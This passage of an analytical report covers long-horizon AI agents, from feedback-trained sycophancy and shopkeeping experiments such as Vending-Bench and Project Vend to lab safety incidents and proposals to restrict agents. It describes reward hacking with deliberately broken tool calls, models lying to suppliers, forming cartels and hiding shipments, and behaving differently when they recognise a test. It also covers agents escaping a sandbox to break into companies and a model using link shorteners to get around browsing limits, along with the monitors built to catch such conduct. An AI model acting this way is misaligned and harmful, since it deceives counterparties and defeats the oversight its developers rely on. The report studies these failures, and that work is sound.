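Pooled learning can also spread a fault to every user. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update. It explained that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company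 had no evidence of a broad effect.

Human feedback only sometimes rewards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreeable responses across three collections of human judgments, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on responses to their own questions, users preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, annotators preferred the less agreeable response 2.3 points more often. Of the two, Chatbot Arena more closely resembles feedback from a thumbs-up button.

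Cursor retrains much more often. In September 2025 it described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent whenever *p* is below 25%. Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

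In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to its coding agent, with new versions as often as every five hours. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made a broken tool call. The agent then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Feedback this fast favours short planning horizons. A programmer accepts or rejects an edit within seconds, so an edit that causes trouble next year earns the same reward as one that doesn't. To train for longer horizons this way, a company would have to wait for the results and update the model much less often.

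In late 2026 the main chat products still used the same weights for every user and stored what they remembered about each person as text. OpenAI's newest memory feature compiles a summary in the background, Anthropic's uses editable files, and neither company describes training a separate model for each user. Researchers have built models in which some layers keep learning while the model runs. In 2025 one group used this method to generate cartoons, which is still far from building an assistant that learns a job over months.

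### Whether memory changes an AI's values

Besides flattery, Herd is concerned with beliefs that an agent forms after training. Suppose an agent was trained to be honest and helpful to people, and it then concludes on the job that some AI systems count as people. If it saves that conclusion, it will apply the same values differently from then on, without being retrained. A filter would have trouble blocking such beliefs because they look much like the useful ones that make memory worth having.

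Herd's evidence from actual products is thin. He cites reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot says it is self-aware and wants to survive, and notes speculation that its memory feature contributes. He concedes that long conversations can produce similar statements without any lasting memory. The flattery experiments are better evidence that saved text can change how a model treats people. However, the researchers fixed the profiles in advance, so the models could not build one conclusion on another over many sessions. Herd proposes testing this by letting an agent save its own beliefs in a simulated, text-based environment and checking how its behaviour changes.

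If an agent did drift in this way, its user could delete a bad belief saved as text and keep the rest. If the agent had learned the belief in its weights, the company could go back to an earlier version, but that would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since.

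## Agents that run a shop for months

A shop earns a profit only after its manager has found suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and sold the goods, and a bad order may not cause trouble for weeks. Running a shop is therefore the most direct test so far of whether an agent can work toward a distant result. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has given language models this job since early 2025, first in a simulation and then in real shops.

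### A simulated vending machine

The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), described the simulation in *Vending-Bench*. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in place. It looks for products with a search engine and emails wholesalers. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. Orders arrive a few days later. A second agent plays the person who stocks the machine, sets its prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on the day of the week, the weather, the variety of products and the price. If a drink has a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, charging $2.20 cuts its sales by about 15%.

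The model can read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of the run. To make up for this, it can save notes in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a database it can search by meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run |
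|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model had five runs. Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing at all.

The human got through 67 simulated days in five hours, and most of the models' runs took five to ten hours. Both the task length and the run time are therefore closer to a day's work than to months of it.

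### How the runs fell apart

Most failures began when an agent ordered the machine restocked on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, before the goods arrived later that day. The restocking failed. A person would have waited a few hours, but the agents went off on tangents and rarely recovered. One Sonnet run declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A run with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, giving one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool requests as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran.

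Backlund and Petersson checked whether runs failed because the context window had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, but with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.56 to 0.75. The gaps for individual models are stronger evidence against this explanation. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window filled.

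GPT-4o mini did worse with more working memory when Backlund and Petersson tried context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every simulated day and never looked one up, though writing the summaries may have helped the model reason.

These results count against the simplest version of the traits claim, that an agent does better the longer it keeps its context. A reset with accurate notes might have cleared the confusion and rescued some of these runs. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover, hundreds of messages after giving up, when the model reread an email and noticed its date.

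### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the final bank balance alone, so unsold stock doesn't count.

The leading models on the new test keep working at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, whereas the original models used their tools much less after about 120 days. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) an average of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, although it was among the strongest models on general benchmarks. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods.

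Most of the year-end balance comes from short cycles rather than a year-long plan. GPT-6 Astra's profit averages about $41 a day, so a week without sales would cost it about $290, or under 2% of its final balance. In Barak and Edelman's formula, by contrast, a single fatal mistake loses the whole reward. A mistake in running a vending machine does that much damage only when the agent never recovers from it, as often happened in 2025.

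An agent could therefore do well by repeating a good weekly routine without planning months ahead. Sonnet's best run in the original test was much like this. It made the same checks every day and reordered when stock ran low. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with vending machines at several sites, warns that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A better sign of long-horizon planning would be an agent letting its stock run down in the last weeks of the year, because only cash counts, or paying more in spring to keep a reliable supplier for the autumn.

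### Project Vend

By March 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to the *Project Vend* instructions quoted by Willison, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff sent it requests on Slack, and people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and posed as its wholesaler. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

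Claudius lost money. When offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff talked it into many discounts. When one of them questioned having an employee discount when nearly all the customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

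The return of the discounts shows why an agent running a shop needs persistent state, since a policy is useless if it doesn't affect next week's decisions. The model may also have given way to whoever was asking. Anthropic blamed both Claude's trouble with learning and memory and its training, which made it too willing to please.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much better business after several simultaneous changes. Weeks at a loss had largely disappeared, and the shop had added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London.

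| Change | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | No separate measurement |
| Required checks of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| Better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item cost | Helped with the checks and made sales at a loss less likely |
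| A supervising "CEO" agent | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times the refunds and twice the store credit |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |

Anthropic never ran the new model with the old procedures, or the reverse, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped the shop regardless of the model or procedures. Anthropic still gives the procedures a good deal of credit and compares them to institutional memory, because a checklist prevents a mistake whether or not the worker remembers making it before. Displaying costs works the same way. Both show the model the relevant fact when it makes a decision, without requiring it to plan further ahead.

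The supervising agent helped little, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights it exchanged messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence" until morning. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The merchandise agent probably worked better because it had a distinct job.

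People still had to rescue the agents from awkward situations with customers. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By June 2026, Petersson thought humans couldn't do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months it had been doing so well that it was a bit boring. His company runs the machine, and this was his impression, not the result of a comparison with a human manager.

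### A café and a boutique

Andon Labs moved on to larger shops in April 2026, with less success. In Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini managed a café with a $21,000 budget. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor tables. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was the cost of opening, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent completely forgets old orders once they drop out of its context window. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

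Luna, an agent running on Claude, manages Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. The employee handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory, according to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). People reviewed and carried out the decision, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

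Both failures support the part of the traits claim about persistent state. An agent that runs a business for months needs to know what it ordered in April and what rules it gave its staff. But an unbroken session is an inefficient way to provide this information. If the harness had displayed a stock list before every order, the agent would not have ordered the second and third thousand gloves, and it could have started each day with an empty context window.

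### Lies and cartels

Claudius was too kind to its customers, but some stronger models have had the opposite fault on Vending-Bench 2. The system prompt tells the agent, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", which is measured after one year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes what models did to raise their balances, both alone and in an "arena" version where several agents run competing machines. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

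| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
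| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

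The instruction explains each model's target and deadline but not why the models behave differently, since they all have the same goal. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model in the table without lying, and Anthropic's models formed cartels in one version but not in the next. Claudius, also told to make a profit, gave its stock away. How a model pursues a profit therefore depends heavily on its training.

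The wording may still matter a great deal, since a prompt that makes the balance the only measure of success leaves out everything else an owner would care about. To measure the effect of the wording, Andon Labs would have to rerun the same model with instructions to make a reasonable profit and deal honestly, then compare the number of lies.

Most of the misconduct also pays off quickly. A false quote lowers the price of the next order, and a refused refund saves money the same day. Neither requires an agent to look more than a few days ahead. Cartels are better evidence of planning, because an agent that keeps to an agreed price gives up sales now for higher margins over the following months. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a game from the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so it seems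 to have chosen the quick gain. Even an agent that kept to the agreed price would be pursuing a year-long goal supplied by the prompt, which leaves open whether training can produce such goals without a prompt.

Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding its duplicate shipments, so whenever it later reads the note, it can repeat the deception without reconsidering it.

A model may behave differently in a simulation than in a real shop. Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the original paper that every product has an elasticity and a reference price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. Andon Labs thinks the model's resulting caution explains part of its low score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which the model's rate of cheating fell from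 34% to 7% when it was told that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That result is tentative and comes from one kind of task. If it holds more widely, a model that behaves well on a test it recognises might behave worse in a real shop. A model could also behave worse in the simulation, for example by lying more freely to suppliers it believes are imaginary. Andon Labs now copies its real shops into simulations, partly to make the tests harder to recognise.

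### What simulated profit shows about demand

Vending-Bench 2 shows that an agent can keep a simple business going through a simulated year. The year costs only $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, which ends with 93% of the balance that GPT-6 Astra reaches for $810.

A buyer would face costs that the simulation leaves out. In the simulation, an agent restocks the machine with a tool call, while Andon Labs charges its real agents a fee for restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). If a person spent an hour a day restocking at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the work would cost $7,300 a year, about half of GPT-6 Sol's balance. The simulation also uses a formula to generate customer demand, so a model can't show that it is good at finding something people want to buy, which a real owner has to do.

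Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removes that help by having models start real online businesses of their own choosing. In early December 2026 its page listed 15 businesses, offering, for example, same-day funeral programmes and next-morning translations. Together they had made 12 sales. All 15 were running at a loss, for a total of $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, so the figures may improve.

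The real shops are also weak evidence of demand, because Andon Labs opened them to study agents. A visitor to Andon Market in September found no customers, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing the startup. Petersson says in The Indie Feed's *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026) that the real test is whether someone would run a business this way to make money rather than for research. In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform. It would be much better evidence for the forecast than any simulated balance if shop owners used the platform, kept it after the novelty wore off, and let the agent set prices for months without checking.

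## Where runs are kept short: company deployments and safety restrictions

Most companies that use agents give them far less freedom than Andon Labs gives its shopkeepers. In 2025 they commonly let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. The labs that train the strongest models also restricted their own agents in 2026, after security incidents. Both kinds of limits are evidence against the adoption claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the companies and labs imposed them.

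### Ten steps, then a person

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents used in banks, hospitals, technology firms and other organisations. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described agents already in use or on trial with real users.

Of the 60 builders who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Because the sample is small, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues found many respondents through events for agent builders and their own professional contacts, and they warn against treating the figures as estimates for all companies. People who attend such events probably favor autonomy more than the average manager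 does, so typical limits may have been tighter than those reported here.

Reliability was the main reason for keeping runs short. In the interviews, teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the models' plans were unpredictable and long chains of steps caused delays. Many also restricted what the agent could do. One agent that investigates faults in live computer systems can write a report for the engineers but can't change anything itself.

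Cost and response time explain less of why companies keep runs short. Teams said that running even the most expensive models cost a negligible amount compared with the doctors and senior engineers whose time the models saved. Many systems also had time for longer runs. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, some in overnight batches.

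The builders of these agents often lacked a quick way to tell whether a run had succeeded. An agent that prepares insurance claims may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails to arrive or a patient's treatment is delayed. Coding is a rare exception, because a compiler and tests can check the work within minutes. This may be why the longest runs in the earlier cases were nearly all software projects.

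Pan and colleagues also found that research prototypes take many more steps than deployed agents, and they think teams reduce autonomy as a system approaches real use. If so, selection at this stage favors shorter runs, contrary to the forecast. However, they compared different systems at one time, and some of those prototypes may since have reached customers without having their runs shortened.

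An agent with a limit on steps per run can still keep memory between runs. The insurance agent, for example, can stop after five steps and leave a case file that the next run reads a month later.

### Why a fixed workflow can beat a free agent

Sixteen of the 20 teams used a workflow, in which programmers fix the order of the steps and the model carries out each one. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. An open-ended agent instead gets a goal and chooses its own steps. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, and it confined the agent to an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

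A workflow can save a lot of money because it has natural places to check the work. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils the whole job. An agent that works straight through must start over whenever the final check fails, so a job of *n* steps takes *n*/0.95^*n* steps on average. A workflow with a check after every step repeats only the step that failed. The table assumes that checks catch every mistake and that each check in the workflow costs a tenth as much as a step.

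| Steps in the job | Chance that a straight run succeeds | Average cost, checking only at the end | Average cost, checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 6.5 steps | 5.8 steps |
| 10 | 60% | 16.7 steps | 11.6 steps |
| 20 | 36% | 56 steps | 23 steps |
| 50 | 8% | 650 steps | 58 steps |

Better models reduce this advantage. If the model gets 99.5% of steps right, a 20-step job takes about 22 steps' worth of work whether or not each step is checked, so checking every step saves money only on longer jobs. An agent that notices its own mistakes gets much of the same benefit without following a fixed sequence. So part of the case for workflows comes from the weakness of 2025's models.

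Other advantages will last longer. An agent that can choose among five tools at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences, and a team can test only a tiny share of them before launch. With one fixed sequence, the team can test every stage, predict the bill, and find which stage failed. It can also use a cheap model for easy stages, as one of the interviewed teams did.

A workflow is a poor choice when nobody knows the steps in advance. The online shop could use one to handle complaints about double charges, with steps to find the order, compare the payments, draft a refund and ask a person to approve it. It couldn't use one to find the bug causing the double charges. Open-ended agents will probably spread first where the steps are unpredictable but the results are easy to check, as in much of programming.

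No 2026 survey seems to have repeated the question about steps, and the survey by Pan and colleagues closed a month before Claude Opus 4.5 was released. Evidence from coding suggests that practice has changed since then, at least in software. Claude Code records show that developers increasingly let agents work without approval for each action. Developers instead review the finished change, which moves the human check to the end of the run, and some companies are now starting to drop that check too.

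### Review becomes the slow step

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | Late in the study |
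|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company met its target after ten months. Not all of the rise is due to AI. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

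Total pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. As Gwern predicted, people became the slowest part of the process, and the company responded by having work bypass them.

The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would not detect harm that appears only much later, so they gave the company little reason to favour agents that avoid such harm.

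This is good evidence for the payoff claim for autonomy, since the company accepted less human checking and paid for more agent work, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. It is only weak evidence for long runs, because the work was still submitted in small pieces. Half the pull requests late in the study changed 61 lines or fewer.

Automated review doesn't necessarily ease the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a November study of a large multinational, found that developers credited AI review with improving quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. The busiest developers may have been the first to adopt it, which would hide some of its benefit. The software company StrongDM forbids human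 code review in its instructions to its agents.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. They matched the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their AI use. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, the added activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, and the extra apps brought no matching rise in downloads.

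Going from interactive to autonomous agents raised activity from 2.4 to 2.8 times the starting level, which suggests that autonomy itself added about 17%. The earlier step, from line completion to interactive agents, had added 71%. The gap between these gains may narrow, because autonomous agents were the newest of the three tools and developers had had the least time to learn them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shortfall in releases by how poorly AI substitutes for people. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. As an illustration, suppose AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally. Output is then

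(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form, with −1 in place of both −3 and −1/3, and under it output in this example could at most double. By this estimate, human effort limits output more than Gwern's formula implies.

A company that reaches this limit can hire more reviewers, produce less code or take people out of the review process. The first two would keep the incentive for longer runs weak, because any extra work by agents would still have to wait for review. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly chose the third, under pressure from a public target that measured how many changes were merged, not how carefully anyone had read them.

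### OpenAI's pause and where the computing went

OpenAI's restrictions followed a security incident in July 2026. The company's agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

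On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, and restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Some work resumed under the new controls, but in mid-August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

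The new rules isolate code that models write, keep risky work off the internet and require monitoring of training runs in which strong models use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

None of these rules caps how long an agent may run or requires more frequent resets. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Even if computing were the only cost of agent work in the break-even model, a 20% increase would shorten the best run only from 5.4 hours to about 5.1. Managers may even be more willing to leave an agent running if a monitor can stop it at any point.

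On 7 August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, so OpenAI moved work on it into more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in that work, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

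OpenAI wanted to keep a risky model out of weakly protected environments, and work on that model fell by more than half, so the restriction did not fail. But such a restriction is unlikely to slow AI development as a whole, because researchers quickly find other uses for idle chips, judging by the 85% figure. OpenAI draws the same lesson and says discussions about pacing should cover what happens to the freed computing power.

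The July restrictions, by contrast, applied to training generally rather than to one model, and total computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their tools. A rule that covers only some systems mostly moves work to the others. If a government restricted only agents with long planning horizons, developers would probably shift their chips to agents with short ones, which is what someone worried about long horizons would want.

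One week of data from one company can't support a much stronger conclusion. OpenAI reports anecdotes of researchers finding new uses for the chips, but some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway. Chip allocation also doesn't measure progress, and researchers may learn less from an hour spent on an older model.

### Anthropic switches off the internet

Anthropic also had incidents that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. By the end of August, it had resumed most of this work with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs.

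In October Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on outside servers through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal effects. It will restore access only after confirmation that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

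The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

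An agent can fill in a form in a few steps, so a ten-step limit might well have allowed this one, and wiping the agent's memory after every page would have made no difference. Short runs protect against accumulating errors and slowly developing plans, but they do little to prevent a single bad action. The risk of that depends on the agent's permissions. Anthropic's suspension restricts permissions, but only for tests within the company, so customers' agents kept their web access.

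### Proposals to limit planning and autonomy

Several proposals would restrict agents before anything goes wrong. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (Science, 2024), most directly targets long planning horizons. It defines "long-term planning agents" as systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Cohen and colleagues argue that governments should not permit anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

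They don't think testing can replace a ban. A capable agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to take control is itself dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test, which makes the first concern more plausible, although nothing suggests that the model was hiding a long-term plan.

Their definition would be hard to apply to current products. The two-week goal of Carlini's compiler project was in a text file, so a regulator examining the model would find no two-week plan. The definition best fits systems that developers deliberately train on distant results, and few current products seem to require such training.

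In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over, from programs in which a model only processes text to agents that write and run their own code without limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the last one. Because this limit depends on autonomy, it could rule out a coding agent with a one-minute task but would allow an assistant that has used the same few approved tools for a year.

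In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" without agency. One part produces theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a measure of its uncertainty. The system would have no lasting goals of its own to drive actions or plans. It resembles Karnofsky's tool, and Gwern's objection applies, because customers who want a job done will still prefer an agent.

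Bengio and colleagues partly answer that objection by proposing that a Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability were too high, so buyers could use it without giving up agents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode and in the labs' training systems already do a similar job, so there is demand for such a guardrail, but they lack the safety properties Bengio wants.

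*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the code would have given up where Claude turned to a link-shortening service. The code was not yet in use for training, and Microsoft plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

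In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering several bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on the traits in the forecast |
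|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Building very capable long-term planners | Limits planning horizon directly |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that run their own code without preset limits | Limits autonomy; allows memory and long-range aims |
| Scientist AI | Goals and independent action | Removes lasting goals; as a guardrail, leaves agents in use |
| Microsoft's draft code | Resisting control or evading rules | Makes long runs easier to stop, without shortening them |
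| SAFE AI Act | Harm to third parties, through liability | Makes unattended runs more expensive where failures hurt outsiders |

None of the five would mainly limit persistent state, although Herd's worry about beliefs that build up on the job concerns such state. Liability might limit it indirectly, because a developer that had to pay for the damage from a poisoned memory file would have a reason to delete such files more often, or at least to check them.

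### Whether competitors will hold back

The usual objection to these proposals is that a company that limits its agents will lose to one that doesn't. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international way to slow development. The Decoder highlights the letter's statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

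The reply doesn't apply to most of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied. The companies behind them kept runs short because they expected unreliable agents to cost them more than human checks would. A competitor who removed the checks too early would have had more failures, so the companies didn't need an agreement to keep runs short, but they will do so only while agents are unreliable.

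The labs' pauses are a better test, and they suggest that a lab can exercise some restraint on its own. OpenAI stopped some training without waiting for anyone else. Its disclosure then prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found incidents of its own, and Anthropic paused some work too. In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and withdrawn over 10% of the environments until it had fixed their faults.

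However, these pauses were short and partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observes that neither company was stopping, and OpenAI was selling products built on GPT-6 Astra by the end of September. The cases are little evidence of whether a lab would give up a profitable trait for years. The company that He and colleagues studied is a less encouraging example. Human review there took time every day, and the company reduced it within months even though no law or competitor had forced it to.

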